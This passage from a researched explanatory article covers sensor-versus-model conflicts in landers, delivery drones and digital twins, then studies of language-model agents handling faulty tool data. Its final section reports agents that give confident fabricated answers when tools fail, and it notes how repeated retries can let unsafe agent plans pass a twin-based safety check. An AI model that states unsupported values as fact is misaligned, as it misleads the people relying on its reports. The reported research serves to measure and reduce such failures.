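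The count can't distinguish a cliff from a broken sensor, and a rule that always readmits the sensor would also readmit one that is stuck at zero. The changes between the rejected readings provide some further evidence. If the lander is descending at 50 metres a second over a level crater floor, a working rangefinder's readings should fall at the same rate, while a stuck sensor's readings stay the same. A faulty sensor that always reads 3 km too high would still pass this test.

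These methods work only if the software keeps examining the readings it rejects. ispace's description suggests that its software did not. Mehta presumes that it rejected all later readings because it had classified the rangefinder as failed. If that classification was permanent, growing uncertainty would have made no difference.

NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends giving operators a way to override the gate and to reset the filter's uncertainty without changing its estimate. It also recommends keeping a backup trajectory that no measurement has altered since the filter started, so that the filter can restart from it. A radio command reaches the Moon in little more than a second, so an override might have saved HAKUTO-R if someone on Earth had recognised the crater rim in the rejected data. A command takes minutes to reach Mars, so a lander there has to correct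 itself.

### The Amazon drones

On December 16, 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, after their software accepted false heights from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. According to Bloomberg's reporting, carried in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), the first drone dropped a package at a dummy house shortly before 10 a.m. and flew back to its landing pad, where the software cut the power to its six propellers while it was still 217 feet (66 metres) up. Four minutes later, the second drone cut its power at 183 feet (56 metres).

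RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces an NTSB record of the accident (WPR25LA063). The record lists no injuries and gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power. According to DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025), the NTSB also said the drones had wrongly determined that they had landed.

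Sources disagree about the role of rain. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that, according to the NTSB, the update had made their lidar more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, and its statement of probable cause doesn't mention any. The evidence that the update led to false height readings is strong, but what triggered them is unclear. Two such failures within four minutes suggest a common cause. A second lidar with the same software might have given the same false reading, much as the backup regulator in Lawrence failed along with the first.

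Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a different kind of backup, two metal prongs under its body called squat switches, which the ground pushed in when the drone landed. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the software confirmed a landing only if at least two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading would not have confirmed a landing while both switches were open. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, possibly because the new drone drops packages from about 13 feet and no longer has to land in customers' gardens. Three people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg that the missing backup might have prevented them.

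Amazon called the report misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She added that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and now used several sensor inputs, so that one wrong lidar reading could no longer cause an accident. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the changes on March 12, 2025. Kudrna declined to describe how the new system works, so outsiders cannot judge whether its inputs could all fail for the same reason.

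Amazon is right that the switches would not have guaranteed safety, since the MK30 is a different aircraft and two jammed switches could outvote a correct lidar. But Amazon advertises that the MK30's redundant systems prevent any single point of failure from causing a loss of control, and one wrong height was apparently enough to cause one with the software it was testing.

A gate might also have protected the drones. With its motors off, a drone needs about 3.7 seconds to fall 66 metres. If the lidar reading dropped to zero within a fraction of a second, a gate would have rejected it, because the drone could not have fallen that fast. The published accounts don't report how quickly the false heights appeared. A gate protects less against slow drift, because earlier false readings shift the prediction, and each new reading may then differ from it only slightly.

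Amazon paused its drone flights in January 2025 but said the crashes were not the main reason. It had found that dust in Arizona could, in what it called extremely rare cases, interfere with the altitude sensors. Commercial deliveries resumed in April, according to FLYING.

### False touchdowns at Manassas and on Mars

Contact switches had not prevented a similar accident on June 4, 2019, when an uncrewed test aircraft from Aurora Flight Sciences fell onto a runway in Manassas, Virginia. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the aircraft had squat switches, but its software registered a landing if either the switches closed or the acceleration changed abruptly. Engineers had set the threshold for this change using earlier measurements. During an automatic landing, the airframe vibrated more strongly than in those measurements and exceeded the threshold. The software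 then set the eight lift motors to idle while the aircraft was still in the air.

The aircraft also carried a radar altimeter, but the software did not use it to detect the ground in this test. The case supports part of Amazon's reply by showing that having switches is not enough. The MK27's software reportedly needed two sensors to agree, while Aurora's needed only one signal, so a single false signal was enough to mislead it.

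Mars Polar Lander probably crashed on December 3, 1999, because its software had stored a false touchdown signal. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reconstructs the sequence:

1. The lander unfolded its legs about 1,500 metres above the ground. The jolt could trigger the magnetic touchdown sensors in the legs for a few hundredths of a second.
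2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. If two readings in a row indicated contact, it stored a touchdown for that leg. A line of code to clear this result was missing.
3. At 40 metres, according to the radar, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck on. The jolt was long over, so the sensors passed.
4. The software then allowed the engines to stop at touchdown. Because it still held the stored touchdown, it would have shut them down immediately, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres a second.

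The lander sent no data during its descent, so this explanation rests on tests. In each of two trials at temperatures like those on Mars, at least one sensor on the legs of a similar lander gave a false signal lasting 25 milliseconds or more. Any signal of at least 20 milliseconds produces two readings in a row. The board couldn't rule out other causes but considered this the most probable one.

A test in June 1998 could have revealed the problem. Technicians unfolded the lander's legs with the touchdown software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly and gave no signal. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed the feet up by hand to confirm that the sensors worked, but they didn't repeat the unfolding test. The error was discovered only when an engineer testing the next lander, planned for 2001, pressed a touchdown button too early and released it, and the engines in the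 test still shut down too soon.

The software on Mars Polar Lander could have rejected the stored touchdown signal using data it already had. The radar showed a height of 40 metres, and the leg sensors no longer indicated contact when the software checked them. That check confirmed that the sensors were working at that moment, but the software shut down the engines based on a reading from more than a minute earlier.

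### Choosing between the model and the sensor

Software that always relies on its model will miss real changes, such as a crater rim, while software that always relies on its sensor will act on false readings. Widening the gate reduces the first risk but increases the second, because a gate wide enough to accept a 3 km cliff will also accept a 3 km sensor error. The residual alone doesn't show whether the sensor or the model is wrong.

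Knowledge of the terrain can help distinguish a real change in height from a sensor fault. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the rangefinder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of developing a 3 km error in a given minute. Over the plain, the chance of crossing an unmapped 3 km cliff in that minute might be one in a million, so a sudden jump is 100 times as likely to come from a fault as from a cliff. If the planned route crosses the rim of Atlas in that minute, a working sensor is almost certain to register a jump, so the cliff is about 10,000 times as likely as a fault to be the cause. Rejecting the reading was therefore sensible at the old landing site but dangerous at the new one. With a terrain map, the filter could have predicted the jump if it had a good enough estimate of the lander's horizontal position.

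| Vehicle | Wrong conclusion | Basis for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAKUTO-R Mission 1 | On the ground, at about 5 km | The software's prediction | The rejected rangefinder readings, a map of the route and the lack of contact |
| Amazon MK30 | Landed, at 217 and 183 feet | False lidar heights | Contact switches, if Amazon had kept them |
| Aurora's test aircraft | Landed, while still descending | Strong vibration | The radar altimeter on board |
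| Mars Polar Lander (probable) | Landed, at 40 metres | A stored signal from the legs | The radar height and the current leg readings |

Another source can settle the disagreement between the prediction and the reading only if its errors have different causes from theirs. Radar, a contact switch and a map made from orbit usually fail for different reasons.

Software can also produce new evidence by taking a small trial step, as in Xia's tests with solar plants. A hovering drone's accelerometer reads 1 g because it measures the thrust holding the drone up. If the software cuts the thrust by 10% in the air, the reading drops to 0.9 g and the drone begins to sink. If the drone is on the ground, the reading stays at 1 g because the ground supports the rest of its weight. The test needs no extra sensor, though vibration like that on Aurora's aircraft could hide the result. The test also takes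 time, and Mars Polar Lander's engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or it might have tipped over. Its software therefore had to rely on evidence it already had, such as the radar height.

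## Experiments with digital twins that are made to drift

In an experiment, researchers can set the mismatch between a digital model and the physical world, increase it step by step and measure its effects, rather than having to reconstruct it after an accident. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have done this with digital twins or the sensors that feed them. Most also simulate the physical side, so the researchers know the ground truth exactly. The harm from drift, meaning a divergence that develops while the system is running, varied widely. It was close to zero in a simulated set of buildings, while a simulated mobile phone network lost about a sixth of its data rate.

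### Buildings that forgive wrong readings

In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated 20 zones in four buildings over 30 days. Every 15 minutes, a controller set each zone's ventilation to its normal rate, or to 1.8 times that rate if carbon dioxide had reached 1,000 parts per million (ppm).

The simulation keeps the true concentration separate from the sensor reading. The reading includes random noise and a drift that wanders up or down, typically by 6 ppm a day, and a few readings are missing. Saad Saoud compared the controller that uses these readings with an "oracle" that follows the same rule but receives the true concentration. Both run with the same occupants, weather and random disturbances, so any difference between them comes from the sensors.

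| Controller | Decisions that differ from the oracle's | Time above 1,000 ppm | Energy per 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0% | 41.27% | 3.588 kWh |
| Latest sensor reading | 2.59% | 41.26% | 3.588 kWh |
| Median of the last three readings | 6.31% | 41.19% | 3.586 kWh |
| Never uses the higher rate | 41.28% | 48.23% | 3.188 kWh |

With eight times the normal drift, the controller that used the latest reading differed from the oracle in 7.00% of decisions. Energy use rose by about 0.3%, and the time above 1,000 ppm fell by 0.2 percentage points. Saad Saoud also combined four levels of drift with four rates of missing readings and tested three sensor-based controllers in each combination. In all 48 cases, the differences stayed below the limits set in advance, which were 10% of decisions, two percentage points of time above 1,000 ppm, and one point on a 100-point comfort score.

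One reason is that the air in a room changes slowly. In the simulation, the concentration moves about 28% of the way towards its new equilibrium in each 15-minute interval. Suppose a zone is at 1,000 ppm, where the higher ventilation rate would hold it, and the normal rate would eventually bring it to 1,480 ppm. If the controller wrongly chooses the normal rate once, the concentration rises by about 28% of the 480 ppm difference, or about 136 ppm. If the controller then makes the same choices as the oracle, the excess shrinks to about 9 ppm within two hours. The effects of the errors also largely cancelled out, because 1.31% of decisions at normal drift were unnecessary boosts and 1.29% were missed ones.

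The median filter was meant to make the controller more robust by removing isolated false readings, but it also delays the response. When a room fills with people, the latest reading may already be above 1,000 ppm while the median of the last three is still below it. A more elaborate controller, which also rejected implausible readings, did no better because it used the same median. Yet the filtered controller ranked above the one that used the latest reading when Saad Saoud combined air quality, energy and comfort into one equally weighted score, so the number of wrong decisions was a poor guide to the outcome.

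A constant bias would probably be more harmful. If a sensor always reads 200 ppm too low, the controller waits until the true concentration is 1,200 ppm. All its errors are then missed ventilation boosts, with no opposite errors to offset them. Saad Saoud names such a bias as an important next experiment. Averages across rooms can also hide errors. If the daily drifts are independent, the typical error at eight times normal drift is 8 × 6 × √30, or about 263 ppm, by day 30. If each zone's sensor drifts separately, one room can be stuffy and another overventilated while their average is normal. Some actions, such as stopping a drone's motors 66 metres above the ground, also can't be corrected by any later decision.

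Saad Saoud did not calibrate the synthetic buildings against a real one. In the base simulation, the true concentration sometimes exceeds 8,000 ppm, so the absolute figures don't describe any particular building. The experiment is good evidence that wrong decisions don't always cause worse outcomes, but it can't show how much drift a real ventilation system would tolerate.

### A radio network where drift is costly

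Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, studied a system in which errors do not cancel. Open RAN is a design for mobile phone networks that lets an operator combine control programs from different suppliers. In the simulated network, one program tries to lower a base station's transmit power to save energy, while another tries to raise it to improve coverage. A third program, the arbiter, uses a digital twin to predict a score for each of 21 power levels and picks the level with the highest predicted score. The score is the network's data rate minus a penalty for the power used.

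The researchers made the twin drift by changing how strongly it assumed six neighbouring stations transmit and therefore interfere. At the highest drift, 10 decibels, the twin assumed ten times the actual power. They measured the loss in performance as regret, the difference between the best possible score and the score the arbiter achieved.

The harm from drift depended on its direction as well as its size. With a small energy penalty, an arbiter that always followed the twin had zero regret when the twin was accurate and a regret of 11.19 at 10 decibels of drift. Its data rate was then about 53 megabits a second, compared with about 64 for an arbiter that monitored the twin. The false assumption pushed every choice in the same direction, where the score fell steeply, so a modest change in power lowered it a lot. With a larger energy penalty, the same drift did little harm because it pushed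 the choice towards low power, where the best setting already was.

The monitoring arbiter compares the predicted score with the actual score after each step. It keeps a running average of the error, weighting the old average at 70% and the newest error at 30%. If the average reaches 1, the arbiter stops following the twin and uses whichever setting has produced the best actual score so far. The arbiter reduced the regret at 10 decibels from 11.19 to 0.55.

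If every prediction is wrong by m, the running average after t steps is

m(1 − 0.7ᵗ).

An error of 5 crosses the limit after one step and an error of 1.5 after four, but an error below 1 never does. The researchers chose the limit by comparing five values on the same runs they report, so the results may be somewhat better than an operator would get on a new network.

The test also favoured the fallback. The twin was accurate for the first ten steps, which let the arbiter find a good setting. After that, the twin changed but the network did not. A twin usually becomes wrong because the physical system has changed, and the best setting found earlier may then be out of date too. Almohammedi and colleagues state that they assume the best setting changes slowly. The arbiter can also test predictions only for settings it uses. While it uses the fallback, the twin may regain control by predicting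 that setting's score correctly, even though its prediction for the setting it rates best is still wrong.

### Adding up small residuals

A running average gradually forgets old errors, so it can miss a small drift that lasts a long time. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds the errors up. Suppose that a twin predicts the carbon dioxide in a room and that its residuals normally have a standard deviation of 20 ppm. After each reading, the software goes through four steps:

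1. It divides the residual by 20 to get a standardised residual, z.
2. It subtracts an allowance, here 0.5, so that normal residuals pull the total down on average.
3. It adds the result to the running total and replaces a negative total with zero. In symbols, the new total is S = max(0, S_old + z − 0.5).
4. It raises a flag if S exceeds a limit, here 4.

In the following invented example, the sensor starts reading 20 ppm too high at the fifth reading.

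| Reading | Residual (ppm) | z | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −16 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | +12 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −10 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | +24 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 6 | +14 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 7 | +38 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 8 | +8 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 9 | +32 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | +26 | 1.3 | 4.1 (flag) |

The software raises the flag at the sixth reading after the drift began. A rule that checked only for single residuals above three standard deviations, or 60 ppm, would have missed the drift. The software also keeps a second total, with the signs reversed, to detect readings that are too low.

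A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but delays detection. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Limit | Readings between false alarms | Readings needed to detect a 20 ppm drift | Readings needed to detect a 10 ppm drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 338 | 8 | 27 |
| 8 | about 19,000 | 16 | 84 |

With a reading every 15 minutes, raising the limit from 4 to 8 increases the average time between false alarms from three and a half days to more than six months. It also increases the time needed to detect a 20 ppm drift from about two hours to four. This trade-off is good for monitoring office air but might not be for a chemical reactor.

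Real residuals are rarely independent. A meeting that runs late can push several consecutive residuals in the same direction, so false alarms will be more frequent than in the table. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) also point out in their review, *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, that prediction errors may grow only after the underlying conditions have changed. Some detectors therefore compare incoming data directly with older data. If a new tenant doubles the number of people in an office, such a detector can react before the predictions get worse. But the twin may still predict the fuller office accurately, so the alarm is only a reason to test the twin.

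### Which errors a detector notices

The choice of what to measure can matter as much as the limit. Mertens and Denil (2025) tested this in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, using a physical laboratory crane about 70 cm across that carries a miniature shipping container. The crane's digital twin plans each movement. Worn bearings would slow the crane down, so to imitate them, Mertens and Denil raised the maximum speed in the twin by 2% to 20% and left the crane unchanged.

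They ran the crane normally ten times and used the highest error in those runs as the alarm limit. The root mean square error, an average that gives large errors more weight, revealed faults of at least 5% in the speed data, 10% in the position data and 15% in the angle of the swinging container. The average relative error detected a 2% fault from the position data. A third measure, which scales errors by the spread of repeated simulations, was unreliable even for large faults. All the measures had worked in an earlier simulation of a wrong rope length.

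Setting the limit at the highest error from ten normal runs would also produce false alarms. If normal runs vary independently, the next normal run has a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of exceeding the limit. With 50 normal runs, the chance would be about 2%.

Checking for drift repeatedly causes more false alarms unless the method accounts for the repeated checks. In *OpenTwin*, Zhang, Hossen and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,000 measurements without drift. An ordinary statistical test gave a false alarm in 4.8% of cases when applied once at the end, but in 51.2% when applied after every measurement. Their own detector, set to the same 5% false-alarm limit, gave one in 2.3%.

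That detector resembles CUSUM. To look for a shift of one standard deviation, it adds z − 0.5 to the logarithm of the evidence after each measurement. Unlike CUSUM's, this total can fall below zero without limit. This keeps false alarms rare however long the detector runs, but a drift that starts after a long quiet period has to make up the deficit first. Suppose the alarm requires evidence of 1,000 to 1, whose logarithm is 6.9. A shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 per measurement on average, so detection takes about 14 measurements from a fresh start. After 100 quiet measurements, the total is typically near −50 and detection takes about 114 more. OpenTwin reduces this delay by tracking several possible shift sizes at once, because the totals for smaller shifts fall more slowly.

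### How long a twin stays wrong

OpenTwin uses the detector to maintain a twin of a mobile network. It continually adjusts the twin's output to match incoming measurements. If the detector still finds a persistent mismatch, OpenTwin estimates new settings for the underlying simulation and restarts it. The share of time during which the twin is degraded is then at most about

(D + R + F) / T,

where D is the average delay before detection, R the time needed to rebuild the twin, and T the average time between real changes in the network. F is the time lost to false alarms, which is αR / (1 − α) if α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm between restarts.

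Suppose that a change occurs every 40 measurements on average, that rebuilding the twin takes four measurements and that α is 1 in 1,000. In the researchers' simulations, a shift of three standard deviations took 2.5 measurements to detect, so the twin would be degraded for at most (2.5 + 4 + 0.004) / 40, or 16% of the time. A shift of half a standard deviation took 68.9 measurements to detect. The formula then gives more than 100%, so it sets no useful limit, because the next change will usually arrive before the detector has found the last one.

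Zhang and colleagues also ran the system against separate 5G software with a simulated radio link. The detector flagged six changes, including an unplanned failure of the traffic source, one report after they began. With nine measurements allowed for each rebuild, the twin was degraded for 16% to 19% of the time. Three planned changes raised no alarm. One occurred while OpenTwin was already rebuilding the twin, and the continual adjustment dealt with the other two.

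The formula assumes that a change begins just after the detector restarts, and a later start adds to D. The formula also limits only the duration of the error. A twin that is wrong for 16% of the time may be good enough for saving energy, but in a chemical plant a single action during that time could be disastrous.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

In *Darpan*, Wang and Buyya (2026) measured the benefit of continual recalibration on real computers. Their system distributes the parts of a computing job among machines ranging from Raspberry Pis to cloud servers, and its digital twin predicts how long the job will take. They slowed a processor, a network connection or both, without passing this information to the prediction methods. Each phase had 16 jobs, and they repeated the sequence of phases ten times.

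| Prediction method | Mean error after a change |
|---|---|
| Twin that keeps its original values | 79.1% |
| Estimate from the last eight jobs | 23.9% |
| Twin recalibrated after each job | 20.3% |

The recalibrated twin moves each estimate a quarter of the way towards the newest measurement. If a task that used to take 10 seconds now takes 20, the estimate rises to 12.5 seconds after one run, 14.4 after two and 16.8 after four. The twin stays wrong for several jobs. A larger step would correct it faster but make it more sensitive to a single unusual run. In the experiment, the recalibrated twin needed about six or seven jobs before two predictions in a row were within 20% of the true time. The original twin never reached that point. Most of the benefit came from using recent data at all, since the simple estimate from eight jobs was only slightly less accurate.

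Better predictions did not always lead to much better decisions. In another experiment, Wang and Buyya used twins to choose among ten ways of distributing a job, and scored each choice from 0 for the fastest to 1 for the slowest. Choices made with a recalibrated twin averaged 0.057. Those made with a twin calibrated on other kinds of jobs averaged 0.058, although they were the best option about half as often. Choices made with an uncalibrated twin averaged 0.095, slightly worse than the 0.090 from always sending the work to the cloud.

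Recalibration works here because the computers measure their own running times reliably. When a sensor drifts, recalibration can make the twin less accurate. If a carbon dioxide sensor reads 20 ppm too high and the twin adapts to it, the residual disappears and CUSUM returns to zero, although the sensor and the twin are now both wrong. Only independent evidence can expose the error, such as a reading from a portable meter or a comparison with the outdoor concentration, which the room should have returned to after standing empty all night.

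The pattern of the residuals gives some clues to the cause. *AgenticTwin* (Hasan, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models explain anomalies in weather data using a twin's predictions, the residuals and a list of known faults, including sudden spikes, slow drifts, frozen values and old data replayed as new. But a slowly growing residual can come from an ageing sensor or from equipment that is wearing out, so an explanation based on the pattern alone still needs a physical check.

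A twin can also match the measurements for the wrong reasons. When OpenTwin searched for better simulation settings, the mismatch with the measurements fell from 18.9% to 10.3%, but only about four of the eleven numerical settings moved closer to their true values. Similarly, low pressure at the end of a water main can come from a rough pipe or a leak. If the cause is a leak but an engineer increases the friction in the twin, the twin will reproduce today's pressure but may mispredict what happens when another pump starts.

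Even a single unknown value can be hard to recover. Mertens and Denil had software estimate the crane's maximum speed from the 50 runs with a wrong twin. The true value was 0.282 metres a second. When the software started from the twin's planned speed, its estimates averaged 0.294 and varied widely. Mertens and Denil knew the crane was slower than planned, so they also had the software start 10% lower. Those estimates averaged 0.279, with less than half the spread.

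### Using a twin to test an agent's plan

Twins can also screen the actions that an AI agent proposes. Vyas, Gill and colleagues designed such a system for handling faults in chemical plants in *From Detection to Action* (2026). After the software detects a fault, language models plan a way back to safe operation and turn it into commands, such as closing a valve or changing a target temperature. A twin simulates the commands before the plant receives them. Fixed rules then check that the plan stays within operating limits, complies with interlocks (automatic blocks on dangerous combinations of actions) and is physically achievable. If the plan fails, the system prompts the model to try again, and if no acceptable plan is found in time, a separate safety system takes over.

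The researchers tested the design on a simulated mixing unit and a simulated chemical reactor. They used two small, now old models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and report that the agents found valid recovery actions quickly enough for both processes. This is evidence that even small language models can produce plans that pass the test. How well a passing plan would work in a real plant depends on how accurate the twin is after the fault.

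Even a rough twin is useful against reasoning errors. If the language model reverses a sign or sets an impossible temperature, the simulation or the fixed rules will probably catch it. The test is much weaker when the plan and the twin rely on the same wrong fact. In the design by Vyas and colleagues, the language models also plan with plant knowledge from the twin's data and models. In the water company's case, the twin would simulate the old valve and show the flow falling, so the command that bursts the pipe would pass. Faults make this problem worse because they change the plant. If a cooling valve has jammed half open, a plan that can't cool the reactor may pass in a twin that simulates a working valve.

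Repeated attempts can weaken the test further. Suppose that every plan the model can produce is unsafe and that errors in the twin give each one a 10% chance of passing. If the chances are independent, allowing up to five attempts raises the chance of an unsafe approval to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). An approval that follows a long series of rejections should therefore be trusted less, and it may be a reason to call an operator.

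OpenTwin allows for errors in the twin by adding a safety margin to its predictions. It approves an action only if the whole range of likely outcomes is safe. The margin widens when an outcome falls outside the predicted range and shrinks a little when it falls inside. With a 10% error limit, each widening is nine times as large as each shrinking, so the margin settles where about one outcome in ten falls outside the range.

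In a test with real radio equipment, the margin was 11% and the data rate had to stay above 30 megabits a second. OpenTwin approved weakening the signal by up to 30 decibels and refused 35 and 40. When the researchers carried out the refused steps anyway, the data rate fell below the limit at 40 decibels but stayed just above it at 35. The margin had prevented one unsafe action but also blocked a safe one. This drawback was greater in simulations with drift, where OpenTwin with a 30% error limit approved 47% of safe energy-saving actions and achieved about 40% of the possible savings.

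The margin also needs time to adapt. In short simulated runs after a drift began, 84% of outcomes fell within the predicted range, below the 90% target. The guarantee applies to the long-run average, not to the first few actions after a sudden change. OpenTwin still approved few unsafe actions in those runs, because it had already refused most of the actions whose outcomes it mispredicted.

Approval also doesn't mean the action took place. Zhang and colleagues found that one version of the 5G software reported that control commands had succeeded when they had changed nothing. They therefore read the result back from the component that allocates radio capacity, an end-to-end check like the one for railway speed restrictions.

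### Plans that expire during the test

Testing more plans can make the chosen plan less reliable because the physical system keeps changing during the tests. Wang and Buyya measured this by making the target computer fail at random, at an average rate of five times a second. Testing one plan took 20 milliseconds, and the target computer had failed by the end in 10% of trials. Testing 32 plans took 618 milliseconds, and the target computer had failed by the end in 97% of trials.

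These results depend largely on the failure rate, which was deliberately extreme. At five random failures a second, the chance of at least one in 618 milliseconds is about 95%. At one failure an hour, it would be about 0.02%, and testing 32 plans would barely reduce reliability. The right number of plans depends on how fast the relevant facts change, so a slow test may be adequate for a slowly changing system such as a reservoir.

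Darpan checks the selected plan against the latest recorded state just before execution. In the experiments, it rejected every plan that had become impossible, about 2 milliseconds after capturing the state. A version without this check first sent the data to the failed computer, which took up to 3.3 seconds for a 64-megabyte file. The check can catch a failure only if it is already in the record, and it tests only whether the plan is still feasible, not whether the twin predicted the plan's result correctly.

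### Testing an updated twin before using it

An update can make a twin worse, for example if the new data came from a faulty sensor. Chen and colleagues found that few studies test updated models while the physical system keeps running. Some researchers stop the machine for the test, while others put the new model into use and assume it is better.

The review describes a design that avoids both by keeping two copies of the model. The live copy guides decisions while the software updates the idle copy and tests it on measurements that arrive after the update. The idle copy replaces the live one only if it passes. Keeping the old copy also allows the two to be compared on the same data.

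Setting the pass mark is difficult because a model's prediction error may be only weakly linked to the performance of the whole system, as Chen and colleagues note and the results from the simulated buildings and Darpan also suggest. A better test would also compare the decisions that the two copies recommend and, where possible, their consequences. But the new measurements cover only the actions that the live copy led the system to take. If a water company has tested its twin only with a valve between 20% and 40% open, the twin's predictions for 90% remain untested until the operator opens the valve towards that level in small steps.

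## Tests of whether language-model agents notice stale or wrong data

A language model that plans valve movements for a water company receives its facts about the network as text or images. It cannot inspect the pipes directly, so it can notice a wrong fact only if other information conflicts with it. Researchers have tested how often models do this, mostly by planting errors in tool results, notes or maps and recording what the agents did next. The models usually reacted to errors that came with a message, but much less reliably to errors that came without one.

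### Where an agent's facts come from

A language-model agent repeatedly sends a request to a tool, such as a database or control program, reads the result and decides on the next request. Its facts come from four places.

| Source | Example | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model has learned from manuals how such valves usually behave. | The company has fitted a newer or unusual type. |
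| Tool results | A lookup returns the type of valve from the register. | The register is out of date, or a sensor has frozen. |
| Stored notes | In March the agent noted that a pump was out of service. | A fitter repaired the pump in April, and nobody changed the note. |
| Earlier context | The agent read the pressure at the start of a long session. | The pressure has changed since, but the old figure is still in the text. |

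A new tool result can contain an outdated fact, as with the lookup of the replaced valve. Measurements, expectations and the agent's own guesses also look alike as text, which helps explain why the vending-machine agents treated an expected delivery as an actual one.

### Errors with and without a message

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared agents' reactions to announced and silent faults. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of how well models use tools. They took place in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel booking service and the controls of a vehicle. Except in the fault-free runs, the test software interfered with one tool call in one of four ways:

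- The call timed out with an error message.
- The tool disappeared, and a message reported that it was unavailable.
- The tool rejected the call, as if somebody had renamed one of its parameters.
- The call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value. The software had shifted a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

A separate language model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, then read the result and the agent's next words and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It agreed with a human coder in about 86% of the 92 trials that both coded.

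Kraishan ran 1,920 trials across six models. The planned fault never occurred in 226 of them, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool, so Kraishan analysed the other 1,694.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
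| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

For the three faults with an error message, the combined rate was 91.3%. The 58.8% for wrong values looks fairly good until one compares it with the first row, which shows that agents also objected to 26.8% of correct results. Suppose that an agent objects to this share of results whether they are right or wrong, and also recognises a share d of the wrong ones. Then

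0.268 + 0.732d = 0.588,

which gives d = 0.44. On this rough assumption, the agents recognised fewer than half of the wrong values. The same calculation for faults with an error message gives 0.88.

False alarms would matter even more in a plant where most data are correct. If five tool results in 100 are wrong, an agent with these rates would object to about three of them and to about 25 of the 95 correct ones. Only about one objection in ten would point to a real error, and operators might soon stop reading the objections.

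Wrong values barely changed the final state, but the last column of the table can miss harm they cause, because the test software altered only the value the agent read and left the simulated environment as it was. If an agent gave a user the wrong fuel level, the vehicle's final state would still match. A missing tool changed the final state more because retrying couldn't restore it. The measure is also noisy, since two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

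The six models formed three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. The first model in each pair is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The reasoning models treated faults as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They recovered about equally often. The gap in noticing was largest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points, and too small to be reliable for DeepSeek. The judge could count only what an agent expressed, so a reasoning model that detected a possible fault but didn't mention it would count as not noticing. All six models have newer successors, including the Claude Haiku 5.5 that Xia tested on power grid records.

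Kraishan also told the two Claude models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was as expected. This made no measurable difference. The models treated 60.6% of wrong values as a problem without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Xia's written instructions on how to check grid records had made no clear difference either. A general instruction to check doesn't give the agent anything to check against. An agent can reject a fuel level above the tank's capacity, but it can't tell that a possible level is wrong without comparing it with another reading.

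### Confident answers from half the data

A missed error does the most harm when the agent then confidently gives a wrong answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measures how often this happens. The agents worked on 30 tasks with known answers, using real files and databases on an isolated computer. The researchers introduced nine types of fault, and every task had another way to reach the answer.

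Each final answer was classed as correct, as a fabrication (it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact), or as an honest failure (the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result). The table covers 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

| Model | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
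| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so a model's success rate is a poor guide to how it fails. The models tested are not the strongest available. The researchers graded the answers with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 but didn't test it as an agent.

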